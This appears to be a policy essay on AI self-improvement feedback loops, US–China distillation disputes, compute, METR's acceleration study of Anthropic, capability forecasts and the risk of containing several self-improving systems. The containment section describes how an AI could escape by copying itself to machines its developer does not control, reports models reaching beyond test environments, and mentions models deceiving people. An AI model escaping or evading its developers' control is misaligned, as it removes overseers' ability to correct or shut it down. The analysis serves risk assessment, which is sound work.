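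The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote the ministry's position that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no evidence. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials had said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but had made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it.

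The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing doesn't fit the American view well. In SCSP's reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or near the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened during those campaigns. Earlier, unreported distillation could have contributed to the narrowing, and the gap might have widened more without the later campaigns. SCSP says that the cause of the convergence can't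 be determined from the convergence alone.

How much each company copied doesn't match its reputation either. DeepSeek made about 150,000 of the Claude exchanges in these disclosures, compared with more than 13 million for MiniMax. DeepSeek may have relied more on other models or made better use of fewer answers, but these numbers can't show which.

A White House memorandum from April 2026 accepted that distilled models don't reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1. A distilled model can surpass the original at a task if its developer adds good training of its own. Distillation probably saves followers time and money, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it's the main reason they caught up.

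tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. If American laboratories slowed down, a rival that depended mostly on copying would soon run out of new things to copy, while one that did its own research could overtake them. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

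### Theft and secrecy

A thief who copies a model's trained parameters gets all of its abilities at once, without the losses of distillation. For that model, the lag falls to the time the thief needs to start running it. But the thief still needs enough chips to run many copies, and falls behind again when the developer finishes the next model. A thief who steals the training recipe has to wait for a full training run before having a model to use, but learns how to build its successors.

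In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. If a company trains such a system soon, they think China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the parameters. They don't report that any such theft has happened.

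The group has run a tabletop exercise that grew out of its earlier scenario, AI 2027, more than 30 times. The game starts in April 2027, after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its parameters. Because the theft is part of the set-up, the exercise can show how players respond to it but not how likely it is. Theft would be a failure of containment, since the developer would no longer control every copy.

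A laboratory can close several of these channels by keeping its best model internal, because rivals then cannot download the model's parameters or collect its answers. Suppose the laboratory takes four months to build each new model with the help of the last, and keeps each one internal for six months. When a rival can start to distil one model, the laboratory has already been using the next for two months.

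Internal use also keeps rivals from using the model as a research tool. The US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own software development. A company that sells an AI capable of AI research speeds up its competitors' work even if none of them trains on the AI's answers. If the company stops selling the AI, it loses revenue that could have paid for more chips.

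Secrecy protects much less against theft and hiring. The model's parameters are still on the laboratory's machines, where thieves could copy them, and rivals could still hire employees who know at least some of what the laboratory did. An unreleased model may even be a more attractive target for theft, because rivals have no legal way to use it.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that delaying or restricting the release of the best American models would set Chinese labs back only temporarily, and would mostly affect the smaller independent ones. The large companies have plenty of their own data, and Chinese suppliers could produce more if there were demand. That is plausible at today's pace, but if the leader's AI were improving much faster, a setback of even a few months could leave a follower far behind.

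### When a network amplifies its own progress

Transfers between projects can keep followers close and also raise their later research productivity. Burtsev extends the reproduction number, which is above 1 when a project amplifies its own gains, to several projects by also including how much a gain in one project raises later research productivity in each of the others.

The answers form a table of numbers, or matrix, with a row and a column for each project. The diagonal holds each project's own reproduction number. Each entry off the diagonal measures the transfer from one project to another, divided by how quickly research gets harder for the receiving project. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is the reproduction number of the whole network, which is the factor by which each application of the matrix multiplies a small gain once the gain has had time to spread.

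Suppose two projects each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and the transfer in each direction is 0.4. Assume that both complete their cycles together and that each gain has its full effect in the next cycle. If each project makes an extra gain of 1, in the next cycle each gets 0.7 from its own gain and 0.4 from the other's. That makes 1.1, so the gains grow by 10% per cycle, although they would shrink by 30% per cycle if either project worked alone. If transfer falls to 0.2, the total is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the gains shrink by 10% per cycle.

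A discovery in only one project also spreads. With transfer at 0.4, an initial gain of 1 in the first project and 0 in the second develops like this:

| Cycle | First project | Second project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 2.14 |

The discoverer's extra gain shrinks at first and doesn't exceed its original size until the eighth cycle. By the fourth cycle, the second project has benefited from the discovery almost as much as the discoverer. The two projects' progress amplifies itself while the advantage from the discovery disappears, so strong self-improvement doesn't always widen a lead.

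Transfer between two projects raises their combined reproduction number only if advances flow both ways. When both projects have the same reproduction number, the combined number is that number plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If each project's own number is 0.7, and transfer is 0.4 one way and zero the other, the combined number is still 0.7, because the follower benefits from copying but sends nothing back to speed up the leader. With transfer of 0.4 one way and 0.1 the other, it is 0.9. American use of Chinese open models therefore matters, because distillation from American models could by itself help China catch up without making the two countries' research self-amplifying.

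A larger network can reach the same reproduction number with less transfer between each pair of projects. If five projects each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and the transfer between every pair is 0.1, the network also reaches 1.1, because each project receives help from four others. This assumes that the four contributions add up. They won't if all four rivals pass on the same advance, because the fifth project can use it only once.

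Burtsev simulates three kinds of network and measures how long, in years from 2026, the first project in each takes to cross two capability thresholds. The lower threshold represents roughly human-level competence and the higher one superhuman ability. Research effort is relative to a common baseline, and the delay is how long a gain takes to speed up later research.

| Scenario | Own reproduction numbers | Transfer | Effort | Delay | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Years between |
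|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | Leader at 1.00, two others below 1 | Weak | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | All three below 1 | Strong | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | All below 1 | Uneven | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

Global competition reaches the lower threshold first because its blocs put in the most effort. The open ecosystem moves from the lower threshold to the higher one fastest because, in the model, strong transfer makes up for its disadvantages. It puts in the least effort of the three, has a longer delay than the closed laboratories, and starts with no project that amplifies its own gains.

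None of these times is a forecast. Burtsev calls all the strategic parameters illustrative, and existing data don't precisely determine the strength of feedback within a project, let alone between projects. He also sets the research effort in each scenario by hand. In reality, a company whose rivals immediately copied all its advances might invest much less, which could slow an open ecosystem by more than the model assumes. The simulations therefore show only that strong sharing could make the final stage faster.

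The mathematical result depends on fewer assumptions than the dates do. If transfers between projects are strong enough, an industry can be self-improving even when no single project in it is. An inspector who measured each project in the two-project example separately would find a reproduction number of 0.7 in both, and might wrongly conclude that no self-amplifying process existed. The two projects could end that process by cutting the transfers between them, even if each continued its own research at full speed. A project whose own reproduction number was above 1 would keep amplifying its gains after the transfers stopped.

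## Which projects could run the feedback loop, and how far apart they are

To keep improving its AI through the feedback loop without relying on its rivals' advances, a project needs chips to run many AI researchers, test their ideas and then train a new model. It also needs electricity, money, experienced staff and a model that is already good at research.

### Chips, power, money and people

Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips available for running models were growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about 10-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run about 25 times as many copies each year. A project four months behind on both could run only about a third as many AI researchers as the leader, because four months of growth at that rate is a factor of about 2.9 (25^(1/3)).

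Extra researchers help less if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that treats research labour and experiment compute as about equally important, with the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of each. With the same chips for experiments, a hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries ten times as fast.

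A follower can match an earlier model with far less compute in its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it marks this figure as speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 1/86 as many, for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Grok 4 scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Kimi K2.5 scores 148. Moonshot could use methods developed in the half year between the two releases, including any that other laboratories had found and published. A project at the front has to run the experiments that find such methods.

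Few companies can afford to remain among the leading AI developers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest data-centre companies invested $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and were on course to spend $770 billion over the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Electricity is a separate obstacle, because connecting a new site to the grid takes time even when a company has the money. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling.

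Customers also compete with AI researchers for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand is growing about 10-fold. A developer that uses fewer of its chips to serve customers can do more research now but will have less revenue to buy chips later.

A newcomer can download an open-weight model and use it for research instead of training its own first model. Staff are harder to replace, because people still choose the research direction at the leading laboratories and step in when a large training run goes wrong. Without people who can do this, a company with a good model and plenty of chips may still be unable to complete a cycle of the feedback loop.

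### Software, chip designs and chip factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves the software used to build AI, chip technology, or chip production. Only the first loop runs in a software intelligence explosion. The first two run in an "AI-technology" explosion, and all three run in a "full-stack" explosion.

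A software explosion could happen inside one firm, because it can use each new method on the chips it already has. Davidson and his co-authors expect such an explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default.

AI projects depend on other firms to make better chips. Google designs its own AI chips, but it relies on manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which buys its most advanced lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Even if an AI finished a new design in an afternoon, a factory could still take months to make the chip. TSMC and ASML serve several customers, so an improvement in their technology will usually reach more than one AI project.

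Increasing chip production takes even more participants, because it requires building factories, the machines inside them and the power stations that supply them. Davidson and his co-authors therefore expect a full-stack explosion to involve many countries and industries. It would start more gradually than a software explosion but could eventually become very fast, and it could happen even if the software loop stopped early.

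Whether self-improvement stays in one place depends partly on how much AI can improve through software alone. If better algorithms get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, the leader will need new chips to keep accelerating, and its suppliers will be able to sell the same chips to its rivals. But a rich project could buy up the suppliers' output, or a government could forbid them to sell to a rival.

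### The American rule on remote access to chips

The United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could still rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A rule meant to stop this took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

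Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the frontier would gain 7 points during a six-month delay. At 25 points a year, it would gain more than 12.

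The forecast depends on Moonshot losing all its rented chips, and the licensing rule may not go that far. Even if it does, it would slow Chinese projects without stopping them. A laboratory with fewer chips can still download other companies' open models and use its AI to improve its AI. The rule also gives China a stronger reason to develop its own chip industry, which would make later American controls less effective.

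### Which companies have begun

Companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, so their announcements are hard to compare. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that some count any AI contribution to model development, while others count only a process that runs without people.

The most specific figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run became unstable, then check its diagnosis. The other 74% includes work where Claude helps but a person directs the details, so AI is involved in more than 26% of the work.

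Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 and more steeply in 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a brilliant change can be ten lines long, but the figures do show that the company works differently now.

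OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026. It carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The company also said that people shouldn't necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, and that the decision should depend on whether they can keep control.

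Google had a small feedback loop running earlier. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A model had helped to shorten its own successor's training, but a 1% saving is too small to speed up the next round noticeably.

Elon Musk said in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models, but he did not quantify the change. Outsiders have seen more at other companies. METR reported in its *Progress Report March - June 2026* that it had gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

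There is better evidence of what Chinese laboratories' models can do than of how much of the laboratories' research the models do. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was among the best models at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run efficiently on AI chips. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that this helps with research as well as with serving customers, because researchers need fast kernels to test new designs without using much computing time. A laboratory with few chips would benefit especially. But kernel writing is only one part of AI research, and K3's skill at it doesn't show how much of Moonshot's own work the model now does.

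### METR's study of Anthropic

METR has examined one company's feedback loop more closely than any other outside group has. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude, which it needed mostly to analyse the data.

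METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

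Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. A faster trend doesn't by itself prove that AI is doing the research, because people can also speed up progress by finding a better method, as they had done not long before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning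 models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

METR had evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the 80% figure in particular.

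Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes it knows useful things that its rivals don't. This is some evidence that part of each laboratory's progress stays inside it, even while published methods and released models spread.

METR's researchers found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's staff described early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The study covered tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

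Anthropic's policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, so it matters little whether the central estimate is above or below 2.

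### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall pace.

Forethought's growth rates can illustrate this. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software about 9-fold, with 3-fold from better training algorithms and another 3-fold from improvements made after training. Together, that is about 40-fold growth a year. If the overall pace doubled, one year would bring two years' growth, or about 1,640-fold. With compute still growing 4.5-fold, software would have to improve about 365-fold, which is roughly 2.7 years of progress at its old rate.

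If labour and experiment compute matter equally, making discoveries 2.7 times as fast with the same chips takes about 7 times as much labour, because 2.7² is 7.3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps rising. Cotra estimates a roughly 10-fold increase, with wide uncertainty, which is close to the 12-fold improvement that Anthropic's staff informally report.

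Both numbers are open to doubt. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd was sceptical of an earlier survey in which Anthropic's researchers reported a 4-fold gain from the Mythos model. Software engineers in a METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the true gain at about 1.6-fold.

The 26% figure also needs explaining if the 10-fold estimate is right. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, Claude would also have to speed up the remaining 74% more than sevenfold. Either Claude greatly speeds up the work that people still lead, or labour matters more in AI research than Cotra's model assumes, or METR's estimate is too high.

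### The revised forecasts

Lifland and colleagues revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts five days after METR published its study. They estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This fits METR's numbers, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

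They used several methods to predict when AI will be able to replace the best human researchers:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent improvement in judging which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
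| Extend the research speed-up gained from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Use the group's main model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was previously the earliest, had given it only an even chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

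The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most extend a recent trend and much of the data comes from Anthropic, either through METR or the company's own disclosures. If METR's 80% guess is badly wrong, several of the dates will be wrong too. The main model had also just failed a test. Keeping only the runs that match the new observation makes the model agree with the present but doesn't fix whatever caused the error. The group considered several explanations for the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

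The forecasts are for the first company to reach each milestone. If the dates are right, that company's AI may take less than a year to go from replacing human researchers to surpassing experts at nearly everything. A rival a few weeks behind would be in the same stage for almost all of that time, but one ten months behind might not enter it until the leader had finished.

### Gaps between released models

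The table shows Epoch AI's scores for the leading developers in spring 2026. The last column converts each gap into time at the recent trend of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI score | Points behind GPT-5.5 Pro | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
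| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8 | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | April 20 | 150.2 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | April 7 | 149.9 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

The four American companies were within about four months of each other, and the three Chinese ones were further back. But the scores are imprecise enough that the confidence intervals of GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 overlap, even though their central scores are almost 8 points apart.

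Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, but by only four months. If the frontier advanced steadily at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would mean a lag of almost seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score five months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which left K2.6 trailing the best model by 7.8 points, though its lag behind Gemini 3 Pro was still five months.

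In a comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models reached a given score 4–6 months after closed ones on public tests and 8–10 months after them on private tests, whose questions are secret. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Open models may do better on public tests because their developers train on similar material, deliberately or by accident. But the private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside providers, whose technical faults can lower the scores, and some closed developers have had access to supposedly private questions. The true lag is probably between four and ten months, and it may be longer for work that doesn't resemble a test.

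The choice of index matters just as much for China's best model. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding tasks, scaling01 puts K3 only 1.2–1.6 months behind the American frontier. On the ECI, the lag was 4.4–5.3 months, with a preliminary K3 score of 155.5. K3 also did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Moonshot may have nearly caught up in coding while remaining well behind in mathematics.

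These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. If the two projects progress at different speeds, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level will be longer or shorter than the lag. For example, if a follower is 6 points behind a leader that gains 24 points a year, the lag is three months. If the follower gains 12 points a year, it will need six months to reach the leader's current level.

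In July 2026, scaling01's trend lines showed Anthropic gaining 25 points a year, Z.ai 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each. Anthropic's rate falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, which it announced in April but gave only to selected organisations. On these trends, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December, 8.6 months after the announcement, and Z.ai about a week later. Both forecasts predate the American rule on rented chips.

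### The tie in November and the models nobody has released

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the previous best score, 169, according to the November 11 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter. At the recent rate of progress, a five-point gain takes about four months. But on November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

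OpenAI can't have developed a frontier model in eight days, so it must have had GPT-6.2 Astra, or something close to it, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The apparent four-month lead was mostly a difference in release dates. The four-month figure may also be too high because progress at the frontier has sped up. The best score rose by almost 15 points between GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Fable 5.2 in November, or about 27 points a year. At that rate, a five-point gain takes just over two months.

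OpenAI also kept up better than its earlier trend suggested. At 14 points a year from GPT-5.5 Pro's score in April, it would have reached about 167 by mid-November, but it reached about 174. Anthropic's score was close to its own faster trend. Epoch AI revises scores as new test results come in, so small differences over several months may not be real, but OpenAI was about 7 points above its earlier trend. OpenAI has probably had something similar to whatever sped up Anthropic's progress.

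Comparing released models can also understate a company's lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview's score at about 161, nearly 5 points above Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic put on general sale nine days after the announcement. For part of that spring, the gap between the best Claude that Anthropic's researchers could use and the best one the public could buy was as large as the gap between the leading American companies in the table. The public didn't get a model of roughly the same ability until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

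The lag therefore depends on whether it is measured from a model's release or from its first internal use. If Moonshot reaches Mythos Preview's score in late December, it will be about six and a half months behind Fable 5's release and ten months behind when Anthropic's staff first had access to Mythos. The longer figure is more relevant to self-improvement, because a laboratory can use a model for research as soon as it works. Moonshot may also have unreleased models, which would shorten the true lag.

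Holding models back also affects estimates of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one can still argue from Anthropic's public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. That argument fails once the recent internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

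scaling01 thinks the Chinese lag is larger than the scores suggest. American laboratories may spend an extra month on safety testing before release, and were probably holding back their largest models in July because of legal uncertainty over cyber and weapons risks. The second point is a guess about what was happening inside the companies, but the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reached in the autumn are consistent with it.

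A benchmark score measures how good one copy of a model is, but not how many copies its owner can run. Suppose two projects have models with identical scores, but one has four times as many chips. That project can run four times as many AI researchers and use four times as much compute for experiments. In Cotra's model, it makes discoveries √4 × √4 = 4 times as fast as its rival.

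## Containing one self-improving system or several

Several companies now run the feedback loop with models of similar strength, so people may have to contain several self-improving systems at once. Containment can fail in four ways. An AI can escape by copying itself to machines its developer doesn't control or by breaking into other people's systems. A thief can copy its trained parameters, or the developer can release them deliberately. The developer can also keep the AI on its own machines but use it unsafely, for example by letting it train its successor when nobody can check the result.

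Escape, theft, public release and unsafe use all become more likely as the number of projects grows. Every project trains its own models, with their own faults, so each new project adds another AI that could escape. Thieves can choose their target, so if five companies have equally good models and four guard them well, a thief will go to the fifth. A release needs only one willing developer, and a company that trails the leaders may have less to lose by giving its model away. Unsafe use depends most on competition, because a company that stops to check its AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

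### The arithmetic of several sites

If each site where a project keeps its strongest AI has a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year, and failures are independent, the chance that five sites all get through a year safely is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. That leaves a 23% chance of at least one failure. Over three years, which is 15 site-years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

| Sites | One year | Three years | Ten years |
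|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| Two | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| Five | 23% | 54% | 92% |
| Ten | 40% | 79% | 99% |

The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. Whatever it is, the total risk depends on the number of sites multiplied by the number of years. A slow takeoff increases both, because it lasts longer and gives more projects time to start. At 5% a year, a single project that finished its takeoff in three months would have only a 1.3% chance of a failure.

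That comparison understates the risk of a fast takeoff. A project that went from human-level to vastly superhuman AI in three months would face new dangers every week, with almost no time to study any of them. Its yearly failure rate would probably be far above 5%.

### Shared flaws, uneven standards and time to learn

Failures at different sites are unlikely to be independent. Developers use the same type of network, train on much of the same text and learn from each other's models, so a flaw in one company's AI may also exist in other companies' AIs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that every frontier company should treat a serious incident at a rival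 as if it had happened to itself.

Suppose that 3 percentage points of each site's 5% risk come from a flaw that all five share and that would make them all fail together, and the rest comes from faults particular to each site. The chance of at least one failure in a year then falls from 23% to about 13%, because many of the failures would happen at the same time. But the chance that all five fail in the same year rises from about one in three million to 3%. This higher risk of joint failure matters more to anyone who hopes that four sound projects could deal with a fifth that fails.

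Safety standards also differ between sites. Suppose four careful sites have a yearly risk of 1% each and one careless site has a risk of 21%, so the average is still 5%. The chance of at least one failure is 24%, about the same as before. If the four careful sites halve their risk, that chance falls only to 23%. If the careless site halves its risk, it falls to 14%. A safety rule that only the most careful companies adopt therefore does little to reduce the overall risk.

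The developers disagree about caution. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman calling for coordination to slow development, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushing back. This public disagreement makes it harder to agree on a single standard, though it doesn't show whose laboratory is more secure.

Time can also reduce the risk, if people use it to learn. If the yearly risk at each of five sites starts at 5% and halves every year, the chance of at least one failure over three years is 36%, compared with 54% if the risk stayed at 5%. Even if the five sites operated forever, the chance would never exceed about 40%. But if AI capabilities grow faster than precautions improve, and the yearly risk at each site doubles from 5% to 10% and then 20%, the chance over three years is 85%.

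The same reasoning applies to a deliberate slowdown. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, coordination stretches an 18-month takeoff to 69 months. If five sites each had a 5% risk of failure per year, the longer takeoff would raise the chance of at least one failure from 32% to 77%. The slowdown makes a failure less likely only if it cuts the average yearly risk at each site below about 1.3%. These figures assume that risk builds up with time. If risk comes mainly from each new step in capability, and developers take the same steps more slowly and check each one, a slowdown can only help.

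Amodei thinks the extra time is much more useful now than it was in 2023, when people first proposed a pause. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

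### What changes when a copy gets out

Suppose only one project in the world has a model good enough to drive self-improvement, and its yearly risk of failure is 5%. It then releases the model, and within a week ten other groups, spread across several countries, are using their own chips and staff to run a feedback loop with it. If the newcomers are as careful as the original developer, the yearly chance of at least one failure across the 11 sites is 43%. The newcomers may well be less careful, which would make the chance higher.

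A theft might add only one site at first, but the thief's copy can also escape, or another thief can steal it. An AI that escapes might run on machines whose owners don't know it is there. In each case, the developer loses the ability to correct or switch off every copy of the model. A developer that sells a model only as an online service can do either if it finds a dangerous flaw. If other people have the parameters, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone replace the old one. They can also train the model further and remove its safeguards.

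Anyone who gets a copy of a self-improving system still needs chips to improve it, and the developer's next model may help defend against that copy. The first theft or leak therefore needn't be a disaster, but it can't be undone. Any later agreement to slow down has to include everyone who has a copy and enough chips to build on it, and some of them may be unknown.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lead developers to take fewer precautions than they would like. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes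 a disaster with probability 1 − s.

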